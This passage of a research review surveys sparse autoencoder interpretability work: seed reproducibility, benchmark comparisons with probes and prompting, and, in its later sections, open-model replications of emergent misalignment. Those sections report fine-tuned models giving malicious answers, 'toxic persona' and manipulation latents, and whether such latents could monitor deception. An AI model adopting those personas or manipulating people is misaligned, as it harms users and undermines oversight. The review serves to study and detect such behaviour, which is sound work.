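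Both gains look smaller in absolute terms. In the SAEs Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents in use. If the percentages apply to these SAEs, the number of matching latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. The steering comparison left out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid label. If all of these had failed, the penalised SAE's success rate would have been 8.0%. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

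Gerasimov and colleagues tried pooling instead. They collected the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Its score on one-latent probing rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and its autointerp score from 0.818 to 0.850, while its scores on SCR and TPP fell slightly. By Chanin's thresholds, only the autointerp change is clearly larger than noise. The method avoids the trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs to get one. It also only partly solves the problem, since some latents became less reproducible again during the final training.

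A third approach changes how the SAE computes its latents. An ordinary encoder estimates them all in one step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) drop the encoder and solve a small optimisation problem for each activation to find the sparse combination of current decoder directions that fits it best. Their method, ConSDL, then corrects for shrinkage and updates the dictionary, with a penalty on similar directions that are active together. They tested it on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models.

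The average similarity between matched decoder directions was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six existing designs but only 1.9% above the best of them. The gain over the best design was larger for the correlation between activations of matched latents, which was 0.78, or 13.3% higher. Training takes more compute because the method solves a problem for every activation, and Choi and colleagues have not tried it on models with billions of parameters.

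Their experiments also show that duplicate latents can inflate a consistency score. Without the penalty on similar directions, a Pythia SAE had a higher average similarity between seeds (0.84 instead of 0.81), but 3,191 of its 12,288 latents were duplicates. Reports of matches between seeds should therefore include duplicates and dead latents as well.

Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that the latents are right. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs that agreed more across seeds also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for the decoder directions. But the features in that data appeared independently, so none always accompanied a more specific one, as "starts with L" accompanies "lion". Such pairs can cause absorption, which lowers the loss, so SAEs from every seed may have the same flaw.

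### Which uses need matching latents

A researcher who wants to use one particular SAE doesn't need a second run to find the same features. If a latent reliably steers a model towards the Eiffel Tower, it still does so whether or not a run with another seed would have found it. Latents can also be useful inputs to a classifier, as long as the researcher tests the classifier on new text. A researcher can also use a latent to form a hypothesis about a model, then confirm it with other experiments. For these uses, a smaller training set may be enough if the SAE passes the test relevant to the task.

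Matching becomes necessary when the claim is about the language model, such as a count of its features, a statement that it represents some concept as a single unit, or a circuit diagram with individual latents as its parts. Ghosh and colleagues likewise recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat latents as scientific objects. The riskiest claim is that a model lacks a dangerous concept because its SAE has no latent for it. An SAE trained with another seed or a wider dictionary might have one, or more specific latents might have absorbed the concept.

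Comparing layers or models also requires matching latents, and shared starting weights can make latents look falsely similar. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope. Latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 may therefore be similar partly because they started from the same weights. The same may be true of the latents that Gemma Scope 2 copied from base to tuned models.

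McDougall and colleagues released SAEs for Gemma 3 with several seeds at four depths, so researchers can check whether a latent recurs across seeds without training anything. They can find the closest latent in each of the other SAEs and see whether it is active on the same text. A latent with no match may still be part of something real that each run divides differently. In that case, the researcher should test whether a group of latents covers the same text in every run, and make any claim about the group rather than the single latent.

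## Comparisons with simpler methods for detecting and steering

Researchers can detect French text without an SAE by training a classifier on the model's activations with some labelled examples, and they can usually make a model talk about baseball by adding one sentence to the prompt. An SAE is worth using for such tasks only if it does better than these methods or needs less information. Several groups have compared SAEs with these methods on open models, and the results depend a good deal on what each method was given.

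### Detecting a known property

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token. The baseline probes used this activation directly, with one of five standard methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks. The SAE probes used k-sparse probing, as in SAEBench, with 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents. Both kinds of probe used the same labelled examples.

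An SAE computes its latents from the same activation that the baselines use, so it can put the information in a more convenient form but can't add any. The researchers expected this form to help when good labels are scarce, since a probe that needs only a few latents has far fewer weights to learn than one that uses every coordinate of the activation.

With many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baseline on any given test set by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helps a researcher who must choose one before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the best method on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

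| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Best method with and without SAE probes as an option | SAE probes chosen in 14 of 113 tasks, average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Same | No meaningful gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Same | No meaningful gain |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain |
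| Altered test data | Eight tasks, 300 test examples each | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression generalised better |

In the harder conditions, SAE probes scored best on validation data for up to 40 tasks, but choosing them did not raise the average test score. The researchers repeated their core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

The researchers also examined why the SAE probes performed poorly on altered test data. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. A language model ranked the probe's eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task, placing "mentions of living rooms" first and a label about materials for scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top latent raised the test score by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, so some of the eight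 had probably matched the answer in the training data only by coincidence. For a third task, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight. The labels helped to diagnose the fault, an advantage over an ordinary probe, but they did not make the SAE probe the better detector.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar negative result in March 2025. Lewis Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. Probes on ordinary activations did better than probes on SAE latents, and training an SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team later shifted away from fundamental SAE research, but it kept SAEs as one tool among several and released Gemma Scope 2. The team's negative result is not fully independent of the one from Kantamneni and colleagues, because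 Neel Nanda worked on both.

### A stronger baseline for longer texts

In 2025, Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported that logistic regression classifiers trained on SAE latents from Gemma models did better than ones trained on the models' own activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Gallifant's team tried several ways of pooling the latents (combining them across the tokens of a text) but used only the last token's activation for the baseline.

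This difference can create an advantage that has nothing to do with SAEs. Suppose that the direction for some concept has a strength of 0, 4 and 0 at a text's three tokens. A probe on the last token's activation sees 0. A probe that takes each latent's highest value over the text sees 4. For a fair comparison, the baseline must be able to use the middle token too. An attention-pooled probe does this by learning a vector $q$ that determines how much weight each token's activation $x_t$ gets:

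$$\bar{x} = \sum_t a_t x_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

If it learns to put 95% of the weight on the second token, it sees 3.8.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes that pooled latents over the whole text at first looked better than the baselines, but the advantage shrank when they added attention-pooled probes on ordinary activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against explaining the whole disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues this way. Kantamneni's and Gallifant's groups both tried pooling, and they also differed in their data, classifiers and methods of selecting latents. Nobody has yet rerun Gallifant and colleagues' tasks with the stronger baseline and everything else held fixed, so their positive result may hold but is unconfirmed.

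### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote the training examples.

| Method | What it received for each concept |
|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept in words |
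| Fine-tuning, including LoRA | 72 responses that mention the concept |
| Difference in means, linear probe, ReFT-r1 | 72 responses that mention the concept and 72 that don't |
| SAE | The latent with that label |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weight matrices. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains a single direction to both detect the concept and steer towards it.

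For detection, each method scored every token in a text and used the highest score for the whole text. The test texts included difficult negatives, which used a related word in another sense. Difference in means and similar methods did best. For steering, a language model rated each answer on the same three criteria that Louapre later used for the Eiffel Tower Llama. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1 came close. SAEs did worse than difference in means on both tasks, and Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive on either.

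An SAE needs no labelled examples of the concept, but this does little to excuse a lower score because the examples are cheap. Each costs less than $0.00006 to generate, so the 144 for one concept cost under one cent, and those for a supervised dictionary of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140. Wu and colleagues released supervised dictionaries as large as an SAE's for difference in means and ReFT-r1.

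Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps the SAEs, because every concept is one for which an SAE supposedly has a latent. It also hurts them, because many labels are wrong. If a latent labelled as coffee really detects the letters "coff", the supervised methods learn coffee from examples about coffee, while the SAE has to steer with a latent for "coff". A low score can therefore come from a bad latent or from a bad label. This distinction matters a lot to someone who wants to know what the SAE learned, but hardly at all to someone who downloads an SAE and searches its labels.

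Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) independently found a similar ranking in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They steered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". SAEs did worse than the logit lens on simple, concrete topics. The logit lens uses the model's own output layer as a dictionary, with one direction per vocabulary token. It needs no training, and each direction is already labelled by its token. Prompting again kept the text more coherent than any edit to the activations.

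Their procedure replaced the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so it also discarded everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Part of the damage to coherence may come from that loss rather than from steering. Adding only the change avoids the problem:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

where $z'$ contains the edited latent values. If nothing is edited, this leaves the activation exactly as it was.

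The choice of prompt can matter as much as the steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues reproduce results from an experiment that amplified a group of sentiment latents in Gemma 2 2B while the model classified short reviews. With the worst of four prompts, steering raised the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 45.3 to 82.5. With the best prompt, it raised the score from 86.4 to 89.4. Switching from the worst prompt to the best without steering raised the score by 41 points, more than steering did with either prompt. A test of only one prompt could have shown a gain from steering of 37 points or of 3.

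### Choosing better latents and better labels

Dana Arad and colleagues responded to AxBench in 2025 by arguing that people had been steering with the wrong latents. They gave each latent an input score for how well it matches a concept in the model's input, and an output score for its effect on the text the model generates. Few latents score highly on both. Published labels are based on the text that activates a latent, so searching them tends to find latents that detect a concept without producing it. Selecting latents by output score greatly improved steering, according to *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025).

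Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, the procedure was:

1. Calculate the share of each post's tokens on which the latent is active.
2. Predict that the post has the tag if this share is above a threshold, and choose the threshold that works best.
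3. Score the predictions with a version of F1 that penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag found on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times.
4. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, then keep the 50 best pairs.

They steered the tuned Gemma 2 9B with these latents at layers 17 and 32 and scored the answers as AxBench does. On several forums, SAE steering matched the score AxBench had reported for LoRA, but prompting was still better.

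The result is good evidence that some Gemma Scope latents steer well and that wrong labels had hidden this. Even with their original labels, the selected latents steered better than randomly chosen ones. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so latents that reliably detected a topic usually also produced it. This fits poorly with Arad and colleagues' finding that the two abilities rarely occur in the same latent. Jørgensen and Hansen required a close match to human-written labels, which may have removed many latents that only seem to detect a topic.

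Jørgensen and Hansen's result is much weaker evidence that SAEs are as good as LoRA, because they tested only the topics for which they had found an especially good latent. AxBench specified the concepts in advance and tested each method on all of them. A user may want to steer towards a topic that isn't among Jørgensen and Hansen's 50.

The topics were probably easier, too. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the new labels being simpler. They argue that this doesn't explain the whole improvement, because SAE steering was well behind prompting at mentioning the concept with the published labels and nearly caught up with the new ones. That supports their claim about the labels. The comparison with LoRA remains unsettled because they took its score from AxBench instead of training it on the new topics, where it might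 also have improved.

This procedure also needed more supervision than AxBench's supervised methods, using whole forums of tagged posts rather than 144 examples per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen then chose a strength for each latent by generating 20 answers at each of 20 strengths. They say AxBench used one strength for all latents, although Wu and colleagues' description suggests that they chose one for each concept. A fair comparison would train LoRA on the tagged posts, test it on the same 50 topics and tune both methods equally.

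When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the procedure on a second model family, using Llama Scope with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, they could not steer the model well. One possible reason is that the strengths they used for Gemma, which ran from 100 to 575, would be far too large for this model. Louapre found that typical activations near its middle have a length of only about 15.

The automatic judge also adds some noise. For example, steering with a latent tagged as ornithology turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a "mousey-looking bird" raised among finches, but the judge scored the text 0 on whether it mentioned the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products. They see its value in checking what a latent does.

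Joshi and colleagues selected latents by how much more active they were on medical, financial or legal text than on general text, and also scaled the steering strength to the typical size of each SAE's latent values. In GPT-2 small, the share of outputs that a classifier recognised as medical rose from 6% to 97%. But one of the financial outputs they present as representative is little more than a string of dollar amounts and "investment capital". Text with the right vocabulary scores well on their measures even when it makes no sense. Their baselines were other SAE methods and no steering, so the gain doesn't show how their method compares with prompting.

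### Giving both sides the same examples

AxBench gave the supervised methods examples and the SAE only a label. Two later comparisons used examples to build the SAE's direction too. For each latent $i$, take the difference between its average values on the positive and negative examples, multiply it by the decoder direction $d_i$, and add up the results. With every latent included, this gives

$$\sum_i (\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})\, d_i = \bar{\hat{x}}^{+} - \bar{\hat{x}}^{-}$$

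which is the difference between the average reconstructions. It is the plain activation difference minus whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping only the latents with the largest differences removes more. SAE steering of this kind is therefore a filtered version of the plain direction. It should help if the filter removes accidental differences between the examples, and hurt if it removes part of the concept.

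It hurt results on language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues compiled the scores for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Each score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain activation difference | 84.5 |
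| LAPE | 80.1 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe direction | 48.6 |
| Difference in SAE latents | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 15.1 |

The plain difference beat prompting by about 17 points, so AxBench's ranking of prompting above all other methods doesn't hold for every task. The SAE version scored half as high as the plain one. Reconstruction error doesn't readily explain this gap, because the SAE method added the unreconstructed part back after the edit.

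The reported settings also differ in layer, with layer 20 for the plain difference and layer 25 for the SAE, and SAEs were available at only five layers. Both methods used a strength of 5, although the benchmark's text also mentions a best strength of 15 for the SAE, a discrepancy that Lamsiyah and colleagues could not resolve. The large gap of 42 points is between two complete procedures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. An SAE was also available at layer 20, so running both methods there over the same range of strengths would be a simple check.

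In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) got the opposite result on three other tasks. In the knowledge-conflict task, the goal of steering was to change whether the model relies on the supplied text or on its memory. The other two involved sentiment and making text less toxic. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds.

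| Model and task | No steering | Plain difference | Probe direction | SAE, largest mean differences | Best of four SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
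| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The fifth column is the fairest comparison with the plain difference, since the last column shows the best result, chosen after the fact. The SAE version did better in five of the six cases. Its largest gains were on Llama 2, where stronger steering may explain part of the advantage. On sentiment, its fluency score was 3.98, compared with 4.37 for the plain difference, so it achieved some of its success by sacrificing text quality. On Gemma 2 the gains were only 3 to 4 points, but fluency was nearly unchanged.

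These SAE methods also used many latents at once. Liu and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,500, and found that success rose quickly at first as they added latents, then levelled off or fell. When they replaced half of the top 100 with random choices from a slightly larger pool, some of the resulting sets steered better than the original. They suspect the cause is feature splitting, which can leave some useful latents with low scores. Their own method adds latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, which improved results by up to 4.5 points. Adding latents also moves away from the original goal of steering with a single latent whose meaning is known.

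Liu and colleagues did not include prompting in this comparison. Their results and the language benchmark together suggest that filtering an activation difference through an SAE can help or hurt depending on the task, but neither shows which tasks will benefit.

### Side effects

Researchers usually confirm a latent's label by steering with that latent alone at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength and steered with one latent, several together or a random direction. They asked tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B introspective questions, such as what fascinates them, and used recipes and car repairs as unrelated control topics.

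Strengthening a Qwen latent labelled as the model's disclaimer that it is an AI eventually eliminated the disclaimer, the opposite of what its label suggested. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained the disclaimer. At a strength of 500, about a third of the typical activation length, the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering with a similar latent in Gemma made the model switch to a collective "we". Such switches may be rare among usable settings, since a check of 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent one.

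Side effects can also appear only when latents are suppressed together. Suppressing any one of three Qwen latents at a strength of 500 left the recipes intact. Suppressing all three turned recipes and instructions for changing a tyre into sentences with placeholders instead of content. The combined edit is nearly twice as large as a single one, so size alone might have caused the damage. To check, the researchers used random directions that changed the activation's length and angle by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three latents (9.7%) and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions (0.25%). The particular directions therefore matter, although the true rate for the latents could be from about 5% to 19%.

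The random directions also harmed the model, reducing the variety of its vocabulary by about a third. The usual checks for repeated phrases and abnormal length can miss this kind of damage. In some settings, they detected no degeneration even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which latents would steer cleanly before steering with them. A clean latent changes the output consistently across texts and disturbs few latents in a later layer relative to the size of its effect. The predictors included how much other latents crowd the latent's direction and which output tokens it promotes directly. Duan measured 300 latents in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

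These predictors worked better than a latent's frequency or typical activation, but the most useful one differed between models. In a test on new latents and texts, the latents predicted to be clean were better on both consistency and disturbance in GPT-2. They were reliably better only on consistency in Pythia, and only on disturbance in Llama and, less clearly, in Gemma. A researcher can therefore reuse the procedure on another model but has to fit it again.

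The consistency measure in this last test is lenient because it ignores whether effects point in the same or opposite directions. A latent that pushes the output one way in two texts and exactly the other way in a third still gets a perfect score. The edits were also tiny for some models, so a latent with consistent effects in this test may not have them under stronger edits. Duan added directions with a strength of 1, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who worked at a later layer of the tuned Gemma 2 2B, found a typical activation length of 772 and used strengths of up to 400.

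Both studies compare latents with each other or with random directions. Their results can help someone choose a latent, but they don't show whether latents have fewer side effects than a plain activation difference.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. In 2024, Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to do this in Gemma models by suppressing latents related to biology. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, and for each model kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions (14%) for the first-generation Gemma 2B and 522 (41%) for Gemma 2 2B.

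The filter makes sure that the model knows the answers, since guessing would almost never succeed 24 times. But a success rate on 172 questions can't be compared with one on all 1,273. Kantamneni and colleagues call the result negative because suppressing latents was less effective than existing unlearning methods.

Later methods either suppress latents only when the input seems to concern the forbidden topic, or use the SAE to guide a permanent change to the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues found that these studies differ in the knowledge they target, the abilities they check afterwards and the attacks they try. Any improvement may also come from the rule for when to intervene, which could equally well be used with a plain activation direction.

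### Finding concepts nobody had named

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of these tests use SAEs for the wrong purpose. If someone already knows the concept, they can collect examples of it and train a method to detect or steer that concept directly. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so its closest latent will usually only approximate the concept. If nobody knows the concept yet, there are no examples to collect, but an SAE can still produce a list of candidates for people to read. On this view, the poor results in probing and steering are expected and count only against using SAEs to act on known concepts.

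The argument explains much of the evidence, but SAEs sometimes work well for acting on known concepts. Liu and colleagues' SAE methods beat a plain direction in most cases. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite an experiment in which, when labelled data was scarce, suppressing latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text).

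The evidence that SAEs discover what simpler methods miss is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues mention two possible examples. Logan Smith and Jannik Brinkmann used an SAE to find undesirable features in a model trained to predict human preferences, and Samuel Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to identify and remove bias from a classifier. In both cases, a person could recognise a problem by reading what the latents respond to. But each is a single detailed example, and the baselines varied in rigour.

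In the most direct test, Kantamneni and colleagues used the labels of top SAE latents to look for wrong answers in datasets and for accidental clues to the answer. The latents at first seemed especially good at this, but simple methods without an SAE then achieved similar results. The SAE was therefore not necessary for these findings, though it may have made them easier, because finding a flaw is harder than confirming it once someone knows where to look.

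AxBench, often cited against SAEs, also gives a small reason to use them. Its concepts came from SAE labels, so the supervised methods could start only after an SAE had been used to find concepts. A researcher could work in the same order, using an SAE to find candidate concepts and then training a probe on examples of the interesting ones. The candidates need checking, as the disclaimer latent shows, and the list will be incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen's relabelling lacks this advantage because it can find only latents that match an existing tag.

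Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to detect a known property, and trying a plain activation direction for steering before using an SAE. They see a stronger case for SAEs when researchers want to explore, or to ask many different questions with the same set of latents.

Testing the discovery claim properly would require problems whose answers the investigators don't know. One group could train open models with hidden flaws, and other groups could search for them within a fixed budget. Some would have an SAE, while others would have only prompts, ordinary probes and a language model to read the training data. Counting the flaws and false alarms each group reported would measure discovery, which accuracy on a known concept can't.

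## Repeating later findings about personas, introspection and circuits

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to investigate why a model trained on bad advice in one field starts to behave badly in others. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. GPT-4o is closed, but open models show the same effect, so outsiders could look for the same cause in them. Researchers have also used open models to test later Anthropic work on whether models can notice and control their own activations, and on circuits, which are chains of latents that carry out a computation.

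### Misaligned personas

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then searched an SAE with 2.1 million latents in four steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and calculate how much each latent's average activation changed.
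2. Keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each one, and keep the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. Steer the misaligned models away from these ten to see whether the behaviour stops.

The strongest latent, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several of the others were active on sarcasm. Steering towards these latents made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them suppressed the misalignment. The researchers propose that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it.

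They also claimed that the toxic persona latent could serve as a warning of misalignment. The change in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misaligned answers didn't appear until the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%.

Arditi and Chen began the work reported in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) before they learned of OpenAI's similar work. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice and measured how this changed the average activation just before the model began its answer. They then used labels, ratings by Claude and steering effects to pick ten latents per model from the 200 whose decoder directions best matched this change.

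One of the Llama latents was active on jailbreaks that tell the model to be evil. When Arditi and Chen steered with it and asked for guests for a historical dinner party, the model suggested Hitler, Stalin and Ted Bundy. The Qwen latents included one for fictional villains and two for sarcasm. Removing all ten latents from one layer significantly reduced misaligned answers while keeping the text coherent, but some misalignment remained. The post doesn't report a comparison with removing ten other latents.

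The ten latents account for only a small part of what fine-tuning changed. In Llama, their similarities to the overall change ranged from 0.08 to 0.13. If the ten directions were perpendicular, they would together account for about 11% of the change's squared length. Arditi and Chen were surprised that many of the latents also became more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though usually by a smaller amount. Some of the increase may therefore result from fine-tuning in general.

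In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. They used Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen, and added the tuned Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B with SAEs from the two Gemma suites. For each model, they chose about 30 latents by their labels and steered with each one. The table gives the share of answers that were misaligned but coherent. In the steering results, at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

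| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one latent | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The paper's summary lists fine-tuning rates of 22.9% for Llama and 24.6% for Qwen, but its full results include higher rates for models trained on bad security advice. When those are included, a single latent had a larger effect than fine-tuning only in the Gemma models.

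Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same lists of most-changed latents. In the three smaller models, the best rate for a random latent averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents. So the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. But only about one in five of the chosen latents worked, and how much a latent had changed during fine-tuning did not predict how well it steered.

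Three of the four successful Llama latents and one of the Qwen latents were also on Arditi and Chen's lists. This supports the analysis, but both groups used the same SAEs, so it doesn't show that a newly trained SAE would contain the same latents. Arditi's check with three seeds repeated the fine-tuning but not the SAE training, so it has the same limit. All ten Llama latents were among the 200 most changed each time, but only five of the ten Qwen latents were.

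The open-model experiments mostly confirm OpenAI's central claim that a few latents for bad characters can cause and suppress emergent misalignment. Their main experiments don't test OpenAI's claim that a latent can give early warning of misalignment, which matters more for monitoring. Testing it would require choosing one latent in advance, fine-tuning an open model on mixtures with different shares of bad examples, and checking whether the latent's activation rises before the answers get worse.

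The explanation that personas come from pretraining has weaker support. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the successful latents, and found many villains and accounts of domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment, even when they were reformatted as answers to prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages, the rate reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent. Pairs based on random pages reached 4.0% in the same model and setting. The content therefore contributes, but so does something about the format or the machine-written style.

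### Latents for deception and refusal

In all four models, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened latents for manipulation and weakened latents for refusal and for the assistant's identity. They could reverse much of the misalignment by strengthening a single weakened latent:

| Model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice | Label of the latent | Misaligned answers before | After |
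|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant role-claims | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety consent warning | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite uncertainty markers | 27.5% | 1.3% |

This agrees with OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, which reports that several of the latents that weakened most in misaligned GPT-4o could also restore its behaviour. None of the three labels in the table is strictly about refusal, so the result is better evidence for latents that keep the model in its assistant role than for a refusal latent.

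Suppressing bad latents was less reliable. Suppressing the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not correct it across all three subjects. Apparently, a latent can be enough to cause misalignment even if fine-tuning did not rely on it. Models trained on bad security advice were the hardest to correct with either method.

These experiments don't show that a deception latent can detect a lying model. Steering with Arditi and Chen's manipulation latent for Llama made the model describe how it would control people through guilt. But the latent activates on educational discussions of abuse as well as on abusive behaviour, so a monitor based on it might raise an alarm when the model explains how to recognise an abusive partner. A test of detection would need honest and deceptive answers from the model on the same topics.

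### Thinking about a word on request

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an experiment on whether models can control their activations. The researchers asked Claude to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, they told it not to think about the word. They measured the cosine similarity between the activation at each token of the answer and a direction for the word.

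All the Claude models tested represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. Most also represented it above baseline when told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1, the word's representation returned to baseline by the final layer, so it had little effect on the output. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction, but remarks such as "I often think about aquariums" had much less effect or none. The result therefore can't be explained just by the word appearing in a positive sentence. The paper adds that this kind of control may not require introspection.

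An independent researcher repeated the experiment on the tuned Gemma 3 27B with 50 words and 50 sentences, and added a condition in which the prompt never mentioned the word. The main result held from about layer 30 of 62 onwards, where Gemma represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. But the effect was much smaller than in Claude and was within the normal variation for unrelated words. When told not to think about the word, Gemma represented it about as strongly as when the prompt never mentioned it.

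The researcher then used two other measures. The first was a set of up to five Gemma Scope 2 latents per word, chosen automatically because they were more active on that word than on others. These latents were active when Gemma was told to think about the word and almost never when it was told not to. The researcher had checked only a few of them by hand, so this measure has no reliable overall figures.

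The second was a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe a single activation in words. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the word. The average was 54.4 with the instruction to think about the word, 1.2 with the instruction not to, and 0.04 when the prompt did not mention it. The autoencoder therefore rarely referred to the word when it was not in the prompt. This test covered only eight words and 16 sentences.

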